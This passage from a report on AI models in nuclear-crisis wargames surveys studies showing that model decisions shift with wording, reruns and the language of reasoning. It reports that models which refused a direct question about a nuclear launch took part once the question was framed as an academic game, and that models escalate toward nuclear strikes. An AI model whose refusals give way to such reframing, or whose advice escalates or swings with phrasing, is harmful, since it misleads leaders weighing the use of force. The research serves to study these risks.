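Other studies have found that much smaller changes can affect what models decide. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of an escalating conflict and asked each for one final decision. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear launch, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game.

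Nobody has a good explanation yet for why AI models escalate in wargames. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between AI players with nuclear weapons and a border dispute, and concluded that the source of the escalation is unknown. Tong Zhao of Princeton, whom Jacobs quotes, suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. The scoring rule could explain some of Payne's results, but not the effect of language.

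Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames that use language models should not inform policy or crisis response unless their users can produce a safety case that others can audit. He would use such games to look for faults in AI advisers. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that current AI systems could reinforce leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information during a crisis.

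Unreliable advice would be especially harmful to a leader deciding how much force to use. In the invented example, the best choice depends heavily on how large the leader believes the risk is. If an AI adviser's estimate of that risk could change greatly with the wording of the question, the leader would have no good reason to give up its caution.
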